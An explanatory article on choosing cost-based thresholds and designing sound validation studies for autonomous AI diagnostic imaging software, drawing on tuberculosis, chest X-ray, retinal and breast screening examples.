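Neither a sensitivity target nor a cap on alerts takes account of how much harm each error does. Let C_FN be the harm of missing someone with the condition and C_FP the harm of a false alarm, in the same units. Suppose a person's probability of having the condition is p. If the system flags the scan, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP, because a flag is an error only if the person is healthy. If the system clears the scan, the expected harm is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when the second amount is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

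Flag the scan if p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If the missed cancer did nine times as much harm, the threshold would be 10%, and if it did 19 times as much, the threshold would be 5%.

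We can use the same ratio to rank the three settings of the invented model. If a missed case does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as one unit, the total harm is 5 × 20 + 990 = 1,090 units at the 95% setting, 598 at the 80% setting and 840 at the 60% setting, so the 80% setting is best. The 60% setting is best if a missed case does less than about 8 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the 95% setting is best if it does more than about 53 times as much.

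The right ratio depends on what follows a false alarm, which is an unnecessary reading by a radiologist with a rule-out system and an unnecessary visit with a referral system. If missing a case does as much harm as 500 unnecessary readings or 30 unnecessary visits, the 95% setting is best for a rule-out system and the 80% setting is best for a referral system, even though the model is the same.

Few programmes state such a ratio, but it can be inferred from their thresholds. After almost eight months in Manila, the MSF team compared scores with sputum results. Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed 7 of the 340 confirmed cases, or one case for every 57 tests. The team raised it but kept testing people with scores of 32 to 35, of whom 12 in 347 had a positive result, or one for every 29 tests. These choices imply that the team considered finding a case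 worth more than 29 tests but fewer than 57. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have avoided 1,579 tests but missed 88 of the 340 cases, which the team considered unacceptable. All 340 people had scores of at least 28. The team tested people with lower scores only if they had symptoms, so nobody knows how many cases the software missed in total.

The cost formula also requires calibrated probabilities. Among people to whom the model assigns a 5% probability, about 5% should have the condition. A raw score may be far from the actual probability. In Manila, 1.5% of the people tested with scores of 28 to 31 had a positive result, compared with 39% of those with scores of 60 or more. Counting confirmed cases in each range of scores, as the MSF team did, gives a rough calibration, though the estimates are noisy when cases are few. The share with a positive result was 3.5% for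 scores of 32 to 35 but 3.2% for scores of 36 to 39. A chatbot's stated confidence needs the same kind of check before anyone sets a threshold on it.

### Net benefit

Net benefit combines found cases and false alarms in one number:

Net benefit = TP ÷ N − (FP ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of people scanned, and t is the lowest probability of disease at which one would act. The fraction t ÷ (1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm relative to the harm of a missed case. At t = 5% it is 1/19, which *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains as a judgement that untreated disease is 19 times worse than unnecessary treatment. At this threshold, 19 false alarms cancel out one found case.

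Referring nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a system is worth using only if its net benefit is above both zero and that of referring everyone. For the 95% setting at t = 5%, net benefit is 95 ÷ 10,000 − (990 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 19), or 0.0043. This is as good as finding 43 cases per 10,000 people with no false alarms. At t = 10%, each false alarm offsets one ninth of a found case and the net benefit is −0.0015, which is worse than referring nobody.

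| Net benefit per 10,000 people | t = 1% | t = 5% | t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity | 85 | 43 | −15 |
| 80% sensitivity | 78 | 70 | 58 |
| 60% sensitivity | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| Refer everyone | 0 | −421 | −1,000 |
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 95% setting stops being worthwhile at t = 8.8%, its positive predictive value, because any system does better than referring nobody only when its positive predictive value is higher than t. The model is still useful at t = 10%, but only with a higher threshold. An approver who sees a negative result for one setting should ask for the results at the other settings before rejecting the model.

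The setting with the highest net benefit always has the lowest expected cost, because both calculations use the same ratio of harms. Net benefit has the advantage of including a comparison with doing nothing. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, plots net benefit as a decision curve for every t from 5% to 50%. At 1% prevalence, the range of t should extend well below 5%, since people may reasonably want a cheap follow-up test at a probability of 1% or 2%.

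*Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, so no single t is right for everyone. A doctor can adjust for a patient who dreads a biopsy, or for one who would rather have ten needless tests than miss a cancer. An autonomous system usually applies the same t to both patients, so its developer should publish the value and let clinicians, patients and regulators dispute it.

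### Moving a threshold to a new population

A model's probabilities are calibrated to a particular prevalence. A scan result multiplies a person's odds of having the condition, and the starting odds come from the prevalence. When the prevalence changes, a developer can take out the old starting odds and put in the new ones:

New odds = old odds × (odds at the new prevalence ÷ odds at the old prevalence)

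Suppose a model calibrated at a specialist clinic with 20% prevalence gives a scan a 50% probability of disease, which is odds of 1 to 1. If the model is used where prevalence is 1%, that probability needs adjusting. The starting odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25, at the clinic and 1 to 99, or 0.0101, at the new site. Dividing 0.0101 by 0.25 gives about 0.04, and multiplying the scan's original odds of 1 by 0.04 gives new odds of 0.04, or a probability of about 4%. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives a version for any number of diagnoses, which multiplies each probability by that diagnosis's new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

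Without the correction, the system would refer far too many people. With t = 5% on the clinic's scale, it would refer people in the screening programme whose actual probability was as low as about 0.2%, or 1 in 470. To refer people at an actual probability of 5%, the developer would have to set the threshold at 57% on the clinic's scale. The correction moves the threshold to a different point on the same ROC curve, so it doesn't make the model better at telling ill people from healthy ones.

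The same problem arises when a developer deliberately trains a model on data in which the disease is more common than in real life. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes this as even more frequent than a real change in prevalence. If half of the training scans show cancer, the model's probabilities are right for a population in which half the people have cancer.

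The developer also has to know the new prevalence. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) suggests estimating it from medical records, epidemiological research or the new data themselves. The estimate matters most when a person's probability of disease is close to the threshold. If the true prevalence in the screening programme were 2% instead of 1%, the scan in the example would have a probability of 7.5% instead of 4%. That is above the threshold of t = 5%, so the system would have to flag it.

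### When the disease looks different

The correction assumes that people with the condition have the same kinds of scan at both sites, as do people without it, and that only the proportions of the two groups change. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* also requires that the disease causes the features in the image, as a tumour causes a shadow. It still describes validation on data from the new site as indispensable.

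If only the prevalence has changed, sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold stay the same. In Zambia, both were lower in people with HIV. At the 0.305 threshold, the tuberculosis software's sensitivity was 90% in people without HIV and 82% in people with it, and its specificity was 72% and 65%. People who have both HIV and tuberculosis often have X-rays that look normal or unusual. Scars from earlier tuberculosis are another difficulty. The area under the curve was 0.76 in people who had had the disease before and 0.89 in those who had not.

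The areas under the curve were similar for men (0.86) and women (0.84), but at the same threshold the software had lower sensitivity and higher specificity in women. A lower threshold for women would largely correct this. But no threshold would make the software as accurate in people with previous tuberculosis as in those without, because the curve is lower for that group.

Rudolph and colleagues, whose team included staff of Siemens Healthineers, tried separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients at a Munich university hospital. Their software looks for four findings on chest X-rays: pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), consolidation (a possible sign of pneumonia), pneumothorax (air around a lung, which can make it collapse) and nodules. They measured sensitivity on 563 X-rays selected to include many abnormal ones. They ran the software on a year's worth of routine X-rays, 15,786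 in all, to see how many each threshold would flag. For each group, they lowered the threshold until gaining another percentage point of sensitivity would have meant flagging more than an additional 1% of the routine X-rays. One radiologist read 200 inpatient and 200 outpatient X-rays to check the results.

In the table, each arrow runs from the manufacturer's single threshold to the threshold that the researchers set for that group.

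| Finding | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Routine X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | Outpatients | 47% → 87% | 98% → 69% | 11% → 44% |
| Pleural effusion | Inpatients | 76% → 94% | 89% → 66% | 41% → 59% |
| Consolidation | Outpatients | 53% → 98% | 87% → 29% | 18% → 70% |
| Consolidation | Inpatients | 59% → 83% | 85% → 59% | 34% → 57% |
| Pneumothorax | Outpatients | 80% → 80% | 96% → 74% | 5% → 20% |
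| Pneumothorax | Inpatients | 76% → 76% | 90% → 90% | 12% → 14% |
| Nodules | Outpatients | 81% → 94% | 78% → 33% | 27% → 65% |
| Nodules | Inpatients | 91% → 91% | 68% → 82% | 39% → 22% |

At the manufacturer's threshold, the software found 76% of effusions in inpatients but only 47% in outpatients, probably because outpatients had smaller effusions. A difference in prevalence cannot explain the gap, so correcting for prevalence alone would not have fixed the problem.

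Only the new threshold for nodules in inpatients was a clear improvement, as it greatly reduced false alarms without lowering sensitivity. The other changes either replaced one kind of error with another or made little difference. The new threshold for consolidation in outpatients flagged 70% of X-rays, though only about 24% of these patients had consolidation. Rudolph and colleagues present their thresholds as the upper limit of justifiable sensitivity, not as recommended settings. The check was also small. About 5 of the 200 outpatients had a pneumothorax, and the software found 4 of them at either threshold.

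The stopping rule also implicitly sets a ratio of harms. The share of X-rays flagged is prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × the false-positive rate. In any one group of patients, this share rises by one point for each point of sensitivity exactly when the false-positive rate also rises by one point. That happens at the threshold that maximises sensitivity + specificity, a common criterion called Youden's J, which the researchers meant to improve on. Their thresholds differ from Youden's only because they measured sensitivity on the selected X-rays and the share flagged on the routine ones.

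The threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity minimises harm only if a missed case is (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is about 1.2 for effusions in inpatients, 3.3 for effusions in outpatients and 39 for pneumothorax in outpatients. These values come from prevalence rather than medical judgement, so they would change if the mix of patients did.

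### How WHO advises programmes to choose a tuberculosis threshold

Since 2021, WHO has conditionally recommended that tuberculosis programmes may use software in place of human readers for digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over, and WHO (2025) kept this recommendation. According to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), six products met WHO's standards after an independent evaluation, and people who screen positive should have a confirmatory test before starting treatment. The software therefore refers people for further testing, usually a sputum test.

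WHO does not prescribe a score for referral. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* gives accuracy only as ranges, because methodological problems prevented the reviewers from combining results across products and studies. In its guideline, WHO says that sensitivity and specificity vary substantially between settings, even with the same software at the same threshold. It therefore calls local calibration essential for each product, setting and population, and provides a study protocol and a web tool for the analysis. After calibration, WHO advises programmes to keep comparing the software's results with human readings and laboratory tests, and to track the share of X-rays that need further investigation.

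*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) summarises the process. A programme first sets a sensitivity target that suits its purpose. It then chooses a threshold using its own data and runs a short prospective study on the people it normally screens, to confirm the sensitivity and count the confirmatory tests. It repeats the check after any substantial software update, because the same score may not mean the same thing in the new version. Experts told the MSF team, for example, that version 7 of its software would probably need a lower threshold than version 6. The target may also need updating, since WHO published new *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) after the Zambian study.

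A full calibration study takes time and money. Carnimeo and colleagues call WHO's published toolkit the most rigorous method but say it could be impractical for some programmes. Their own method is cheaper and produced a workable threshold within weeks, but it cannot show whether a programme has met a sensitivity target, because that would require sputum tests from people with low scores and no symptoms.

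### Two thresholds with an abstention band

With one threshold, a scan that scores just above it gets the same result as one far above it. A developer can instead set two thresholds. The system clears scans below the lower one, flags scans above the upper one, and abstains on those in between, which go to a clinician.

The cost argument extends to this case. Let C_A be the cost of passing a scan to a clinician, including the clinician's time and the harm from any mistakes the clinician is likely to make. Clearing a scan is better than abstaining when p × C_FN is less than C_A. Flagging it is better than abstaining when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than C_A. This gives:

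Lower threshold = C_A ÷ C_FN

Upper threshold = 1 − C_A ÷ C_FP

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 19 to a missed case and 0.25 to a clinician's reading. The system should clear scans with a probability of disease below 1.3%, flag those above 75% and refer the rest to a clinician. If the loss for a reading is 0.5, the referred range narrows to between 2.6% and 50%. At 0.95 the range disappears, leaving a single threshold of 5%.

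Kazemzadeh and colleagues did not use their two thresholds in this way, but their results show roughly what would have happened if they had. The counts below come from the rounded sensitivities and specificities.

| Software score | With tuberculosis | Without tuberculosis | Share with tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.465 (flag) | 150 | 294 | 34% |
| 0.305 to 0.465 (abstain) | 17 | 196 | 8% |
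| Below 0.305 (clear) | 25 | 1,145 | 2% |

The software would have abstained on 213 people, or 12%. The radiologists in the study found 76% of cases on average, with 82% specificity. If they were as accurate on these 213 X-rays, they would find 13 of the 17 cases and send 35 of the 196 people without tuberculosis for a sputum test. Compared with testing all 213, this would avoid about 165 tests and miss 4 people with tuberculosis. The radiologists would probably do somewhat worse, since they and the software tended to struggle with the same groups of patients. When the follow-up test is cheap and safe, it may be better to test everyone on whom the software abstains than to ask a radiologist.

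Abstention does not help the 25 people with tuberculosis who scored below 0.305. A thoracic radiologist reviewed a sample of disagreements and found that the cases the software had missed looked normal apart from mild scarring or old calcified spots. An abstention band around the threshold catches scans with middling scores, but a model can give a very low score to an image it misreads. The system should therefore abstain, whatever the score, when the image quality is poor or the patient is of a kind the developer never tested.

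Abstaining can also make a system look more accurate than it is. If the researchers had left out the 213 people in the band, they could have reported 86% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a better pair than either threshold gives alone. A developer should therefore report the share of scans on which the system abstains and its accuracy when each abstention counts as a flag.

Somebody has to read the scans on which the system abstains, and there can be many. In the invented screening programme, a lower threshold at the 95% setting and an upper one at the 60% setting would have the system flag 100 people, 60 of them correctly, and clear 8,915, of whom 5 would have the condition being screened for. A clinician would read the remaining 985 scans, which would include 35 cases. A rule-out system has no upper threshold, so clinicians would also read the 100 flagged scans.

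The clinician who reads these scans must be qualified to interpret that kind of image and have time set aside for it. A primary care clinic that buys a retinal camera because it has no eye specialist has nobody on staff who can read them, so it has to retest or refer the patient. The operator also needs a rule for scans that nobody reads in time. The safest is to treat them as flagged, because a patient who hears nothing may assume the scan was normal.

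## Designing the validation study

The earlier calculations took sensitivity and specificity as given. Developers get these figures from a validation study, in which researchers run the software on scans from people whose true condition they establish by other means. Vasilev's group judged five of the 11 chest X-ray studies in their review to be at high risk of bias, so published figures can be far from the software's accuracy in practice. Most of the errors below make the software look more accurate than it is.

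### Stating the intended use

The intended use defines which patients the system is for, which machine takes the image, who operates it, which condition it looks for, what result it may give and what happens next. IDx-DR, for example, is intended for only one group of patients, one model of camera and one disease.

"Normal chest X-ray" is much harder to define. Nash and colleagues describe a study that counted an X-ray as normal only if it showed no chronic changes or anatomical variants, and classed X-rays with minor findings as "unremarkable". If a developer doesn't settle the definition before seeing the results, an old scar can count as an abnormality when the software flags it and as normal when the software clears it. Nash and colleagues want manufacturers to disclose their definition, and the profession or a regulator to set limits on it.

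*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), a tool for judging the quality of diagnostic accuracy studies, has reviewers describe the ideal trial for their question before they assess any real one. A developer can do the same when designing a validation study. For a rule-out system in breast screening, the ideal trial would include every woman who attends, run the software once at a fixed threshold, and give all the women a definitive test for cancer. Nobody can run that trial, because doctors cannot biopsy thousands of healthy women, but describing it shows where the real study departs from it and so where bias can enter.

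### Testing the software without a reader

An autonomous result reaches the patient unchanged, so the study has to score the software's own output. Many AI trials in radiology instead measure how well radiologists perform with the software's help. For example, the maker of a tool that marks suspicious areas has to show that it improves radiologists' performance, according to the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). Typically, a group of radiologists reads the same scans with and without the software, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't remember the scans.

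Suppose a trial compares radiologists working alone with radiologists using the software, and 100 of the people in it have cancer. The radiologists find 83 of the cancers alone and 90 with the software, so the trial succeeds. On its own, the software flags 63 of the cancers the radiologists found alone and the 7 they missed, for a total of 70. Replacing the radiologists with this software would lower the number of cancers found from 83 to 70. The trial would also leave out many of the software's false alarms, because the radiologists would have dismissed them.

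Most of the evidence on AI in breast screening comes from studies in which a person also read the mammograms. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million exams. Four of them also tested the software without a human reader, but the reviewers left those results out of the pooled analysis because nobody screens that way. In one of the 13, the Swedish randomised trial MASAI, radiologists working with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard double reading, with 44% fewer readings. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, though, so the trial cannot show how many cancers the software would have missed alone.

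A rule-out system's "normal" results need to be tested on their own. In another Swedish study in the review, researchers simulated having software clear about half of 14,772 exams while two radiologists read the rest. This arrangement detected 121 of the 127 cancers found by double reading every exam. The software had cleared the other six.

The FDA makes the same distinction in draft guidance from January 2025, which it still plans to finalise. Reader studies suit devices that assist a clinician, while testing the model alone matters more as a device becomes more autonomous. The FDA also wants evidence that users understand the output and act on it correctly. With an autonomous system, users include the staff member who takes the image and any patient who receives the result directly.

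### Choosing a comparator

Whether 85% sensitivity is good enough depends on what patients would get otherwise. If the software replaces a radiologist's report, the natural comparison is with the average radiologist who writes those reports, with access to the patient's history and earlier scans. Nash and colleagues propose that autonomous software should be non-inferior to the UK's competency standards for people who report chest X-rays. In a non-inferiority test, the developer sets a margin in advance for how much worse the software may be, say three percentage points. The software passes only if the data rule out a larger gap, so a generous margin lets inferior software pass.

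The right comparator can differ between countries. Breast screening usually has two readers in Europe and one in the US, so software that matches a single American radiologist may still be worse than European practice. A panel of specialists with unlimited time is even harder to match, but few patients get such a reading. Panels are more useful for deciding which patients in the study have the disease.

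Having the software and the readers interpret the same scans is most efficient, because only the patients on whom they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Topcu, Subaşı and Saydın (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of limited gastric biopsy strategies for detecting premalignant gastric lesions*, used this design to compare two places to take stomach samples. Samples from one site identified 64 of the 74 patients with lesions, and samples from the other identified 50. The difference came from 20 patients identified only at the first site and 6 identified only at the second.

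Where there is no radiologist or eye specialist, the alternative to an AI reading may be no reading at all, so a less accurate test can lead to more diagnoses. Suppose 100 people at a clinic have eye disease that needs treatment. A specialist would detect 95% of cases, but only 50 of the 100 travel to see one, so about 48 get a diagnosis. An AI camera in the clinic detects 87 of the 100 cases, and 60 of those 87 people then go to the specialist, who diagnoses about 57.

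Almost any system finds more cases than no reading, so a study that compares the two also has to count the harm. Healthy people who test positive take up specialist appointments, and some of the 13 people the camera missed might have seen a specialist if nobody had told them their result was negative. The fairest study would assign some clinics to use the system and others to carry on as before, then compare how many people in each group receive the treatment they need.

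### Choosing the patients

The safest sample is consecutive, meaning it includes everyone who fits the intended use, in the order they arrive. When the disease is rare, this requires a great many scans, so researchers often enrich the sample with extra cases.

Enrichment inflates sensitivity when the added cases are unusually obvious. Software that finds 99% of large tumours and 75% of small ones would have a sensitivity of 85% in a screening programme where 40% of the cancers are large, but 97% in a cancer hospital's collection where 90% are large. Choosing unusually clean images for the healthy group inflates specificity in the same way. Positive predictive value from an enriched sample is also meaningless until it is recalculated at the real prevalence.

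For devices that assist a reader, the FDA accepts test sets enriched with diseased cases, and even with extra difficult ones, but advises against selecting cases based on the software's performance on them. A sound compromise is to take every case of disease from a consecutive archive and add a random sample of its healthy scans. Sensitivity and specificity then apply to the original population, and experts have far fewer scans to review.

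Only three of the 11 chest X-ray studies in Vasilev's review used samples that reflected the general population. The reviewers estimated a specificity of about 100% for the general population and 70% for hospital patients. However, specificity varied widely among the three general-population studies, and one of them, a study of Korean health checks, had a specificity of 48%.

### Establishing who has the disease

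The best reference standard is one that does not depend on the image being tested, such as a biopsy, a laboratory test, a CT scan for a finding on an X-ray, or a long enough follow-up. Even a biopsy involves judgement. When a second pathologist re-examined samples from 45 of Topcu's patients, the two pathologists agreed only moderately on whether the stomach lining had thinned (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

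A validation study that takes the shortcut of checking a model against existing radiology reports can overstate the model's sensitivity. Developers often train models on old reports too, because hospitals have so many, and the model then learns the radiologists' errors along with their skill. Radiologists missed about 17% of the cancers in Bernstein's mammography data, so for every 100 cancers the reports would mention 83. Suppose a model trained on such reports finds 78 of those 83 but only 2 of the other 17. Measured against the reports, its sensitivity is 94%, and the two extra cancers it found count as false positives. Its true sensitivity is 80%.

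If no independent test exists, several experts can read each scan separately and settle their disagreements. They must not see the software's output, since it could sway them. They also have to review scans on which the software agreed with the original report, because otherwise they would miss any error that both made.

### When only flagged patients get the confirmatory test

Doctors rarely order an invasive test for someone whose scan looks normal. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* cites invasiveness, cost and ethics as the reasons. This causes verification bias, in which the software's output influences who gets checked.

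In the invented screening programme with the threshold set at 80% sensitivity, 100 of 10,000 people have cancer. The software flags 80 of them, along with 198 healthy people, and misses the other 20. Doctors test everyone it flagged. Of the 20 people with missed cancers, two develop symptoms during the study and get a diagnosis, and the researchers count the other 18 as healthy. The researchers therefore know of 82 cancers, 80 of which the software found, so they report a sensitivity of 98% when the true figure is 80%. Specificity hardly changes, because adding 18 people to the 9,900 who are healthy makes little difference.

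Some researchers leave out everyone who had no definitive test, which can overstate sensitivity and understate specificity. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate this with 500 hypothetical patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 40 of the 400 with normal ones. Among the biopsied patients, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%. After a correction for the patients who had no biopsy, sensitivity is 57% and specificity is 91%.

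AI studies often confirm the diagnosis for only some of their patients. Only seven of the 13 breast-screening studies in Sossavi's review checked the women with negative screens against a cancer registry. The other six counted only the cancers that screening had found. In thyroid nodule research, usually only patients who had surgery had a tissue diagnosis. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* concludes that the accuracy of AI trained and tested on these patients is probably overestimated.

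Bias can also hide false alarms. Vasilev's review includes a general-population study of 575,549 X-rays, which also has Vasilev as first author. The reviewers derived counts of 260,058 true positives and no false positives for this study. That would mean 45% of the people had an abnormal X-ray, far above the 1% to 20% the review gives as usual. Perhaps the researchers checked the scans the software had cleared but accepted its flags as correct.

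If the definitive test is cheap and safe, researchers can give it to every patient, as with sputum tests for tuberculosis. Otherwise, they can follow all the patients through a registry, though a short follow-up misses slow-growing cancers and a long one includes cancers that began after the scan. Using a better reference test for flagged patients than for cleared ones tends to inflate both sensitivity and specificity, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*.

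A third remedy is to give the definitive test to a random sample of the people the software cleared, then scale up the results to the whole group. This works poorly when disease is rare. A 10% sample of the 9,722 people cleared in our example would contain two of the 20 missed cancers on average. About one time in eight it would contain none, making the estimated sensitivity 100%, while a sample with four would give an estimate of 67%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in simulations of a 5,000-person screening study that verified 10% of participants. Their corrected estimates were about as precise as those from a study 98% smaller in which everyone had the definitive test.

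Researchers can compare the sensitivity of AI and radiologists without measuring the actual sensitivity of either. If they follow up everyone the software or the radiologists flag, they can compare how many cancers each found without knowing how many both missed. In a Swedish study of 55,581 women that Sossavi's group reviewed, AI alone found 4.43 cancers per 1,000 exams and two radiologists found 4.50, a ratio of 0.98.

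### Fixing the threshold before the test

A developer needs three separate sets of patients: one to train the model, one to choose the threshold and compare versions, and one for the final test. All of a patient's scans have to stay in one set, or the model may be tested on someone it has already learned from. The developer should write down the threshold and the conditions for success before anyone runs the software on the test set.

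If developers use the test set to choose between versions of a model, the winner's measured accuracy will tend to be too high, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on the same 50 patients with the disease, and each version truly finds 85% of cases. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will find about 94% on average. In a new group of patients, that version would find about 85%.

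Google's tuberculosis software shows why researchers should choose a threshold on one group of patients and test it on another. If the researchers had chosen its threshold on the main study's patients instead of a pilot group, they could have reported 90% sensitivity, and nobody would have seen the shortfall. In one of the 13 breast-screening studies, the researchers picked the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity on the test set. Sossavi and colleagues also marked three simulation studies as unclear because the researchers had not fixed the threshold in advance.

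The FDA's draft guidance recommends withholding the test data from the model's developers to prevent "opportunistic tweaking". It also calls for comparing the tested version with the released one. A developer who changes the threshold after an unwelcome result needs test data from new patients, because the original test set has now been used for tuning.

### Counting every failed image

Some images are blurred, cropped or too dark, and some scans never reach the software. These failures are often more common in ill patients. For example, a breathless patient may move during a chest X-ray, and a cataract can obscure the retina.

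Suppose 1,000 people take part, 100 of them with the disease. The software cannot read the images of 15 people with the disease and 60 without it. Among the rest, it flags 80 of 85 people with the disease and 84 of 840 without it. The results depend on how the researchers handle the 75 unreadable cases.

| Treatment of unreadable images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the study | 94% | 90% |
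| Counted as referrals | 95% | 84% |
| Counted as no referral | 80% | 91% |

Leaving out the failed photographs gives the best-looking pair of numbers, but those numbers apply only to a clinic where every photograph works. The right row depends on what happens to patients whose photographs fail. If the clinic refers them all and they all go, the second row is correct. If only half go, the system leads to a diagnosis for about 88 of the 100 ill people.

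The study should count everyone who was due to have a scan. The FDA recommends a table that accounts for every person enrolled. The people who will take the images in routine use should also take them in the study, because an experienced photographer would produce fewer failed images than a newly trained clinic assistant.

Some patients also have no reference test result, because they refuse the biopsy or move away. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that excluding these patients overstates sensitivity and understates specificity if flagged patients are more likely to have the reference test. Researchers can report the results twice, once assuming that all these patients were ill and once assuming that all were healthy.

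### Working out how many scans are enough

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of people with the disease, however many healthy people take part. The number needed is:

Patients with the disease = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval, and the margin is how far the interval extends on either side of the estimate. Measuring a sensitivity of 95% to within 3 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.03², or 203, scans from patients with the disease. Dividing by the prevalence gives the number of consecutive scans needed, which is about 20,000 at a prevalence of 1%.

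| Margin around 95% sensitivity | People with the disease | Scans at 20% prevalence | Scans at 1% prevalence | Scans at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 73 | 365 | 7,300 | 73,000 |
| ±3 points | 203 | 1,015 | 20,300 | 203,000 |
| ±2 points | 457 | 2,285 | 45,700 | 457,000 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of patients needed when sensitivity is close to 100%. For the same 95% sensitivity and interval width, a table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which concerns a blood test, gives 238 patients with the condition. At 1% prevalence, finding that many would take 23,800 scans.

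*What is the significance of a new breast mass in women* used a margin of 5 points to arrive at the 365 patients in the table's first row. That margin may be too wide if a regulator requires the whole interval to lie above 90%. With 73 cases and a true sensitivity of 95%, the lower end falls at about 90%, so the study has a roughly even chance of passing. With 203 cases, the lower end falls at about 92%.

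Specificity needs a separate calculation. Measuring 90% specificity to within 1 percentage point takes about 3,500 healthy people, and a sample of 20,000 scans at 1% prevalence has more than enough. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* describes the conventional method as calculating the total sample size needed for sensitivity and for specificity, then using the larger.

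Researchers sometimes apply the formula to everyone in the study instead of only those with the disease. Topcu and colleagues reported making this mistake when they planned their stomach study. Their protocol called for at least 278 patients, but they needed 196 with lesions, or about 784 in all. They enrolled 300, of whom 74 had lesions, so their margin of error was about 8 percentage points instead of 5.

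Sossavi's group required at least 10,000 exams in most of the retrospective studies they included, unless a study had at least 100 screen-detected cancers. They reasoned that 10,000 exams would include about 50 cancers and give the cancer detection rate to within 0.14 percentage points. That is precise enough for their review, though the rate itself is only about 0.5%. But 50 cancers are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, since an estimate of 85% could be off by 10 percentage points either way.

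Prevalence can also turn out lower than planned. If it were 0.7% instead of 1%, 20,000 scans would contain 140 cases and the margin would widen to 3.6 points. The simplest protection is to keep recruiting until the study has the planned 203 cases, without anyone checking the software's accuracy before then.

### Testing subgroups and sites

A system can work well on average but badly for one group, as happened in Zambia for people with HIV. The FDA recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, site and equipment, including camera brand, and by the operator's skill where that matters. It does not expect each subgroup to be large enough for a firm conclusion unless the developer makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

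A validation study of an autonomous system may include too few patients from a minority group to measure sensitivity well in that group. If 20 of the 203 patients with the disease belong to the group, the estimate of the system's sensitivity for them has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a true value of 85% would be hard to distinguish from 95%. A developer who expects a group to be harder to diagnose, for medical reasons or because the training data had few such patients, should recruit extra cases from that group and weight their results by the group's real share of patients when calculating the average.

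The FDA suggests using at least three sites in different parts of the US, and regards a single site as generally inadequate. Hospitals differ in their machines, patients and habits, and these differences can mislead a model. If most of the cancers in the training data come from one hospital and most of the healthy scans from another, a model can score well by recognising the first hospital's scanner, and would also score well on a test set with the same mixture. To prevent this, researchers should take both ill and healthy patients from every site, and include at least one site that contributed no training data.

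### Running silently on live scans

Archived scans have usually been cleaned up, whereas a silent run tests the software on every new scan as it arrives. Neither clinicians nor patients see the results, and care continues as before. The developer can see how the software handles a rotated image, a wrist X-ray filed as a chest X-ray, a child in an adult clinic or a server that stops responding. The developer also learns what share of scans the software flags and what share it abstains on, which the clinic needs to know to plan follow-up.

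Few autonomous systems have gone through published prospective tests on a live stream of scans. Only two of the 11 chest X-ray studies in Vasilev's review were of this kind. One was the Moscow group's study, which had no false positives. The other, from Singapore, was rated at high risk of bias, partly because its patients may not all have had the same reference standard.

A silent run cannot show how people will behave once the results affect patient care, including whether reading a batch of flagged scans biases radiologists. Sossavi and colleagues cite evidence from breast screening that simulating radiologists' decisions on disputed exams underestimates AI's effect on the numbers of cancers found and women recalled, and they recommend using live data instead. The cautious next step is a limited period in which the software issues results but a radiologist still reads the cleared scans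 soon afterwards.

### Testing at each new site

Each hospital or clinic should repeat the validation on a smaller scale before its patients receive results. The American College of Radiology has approved guidance with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine that includes evaluating AI tools before deployment (ACR, 2026). The guidance is written for imaging departments. A primary care clinic may have nobody who can do the evaluation, in which case the supplier would have to help.

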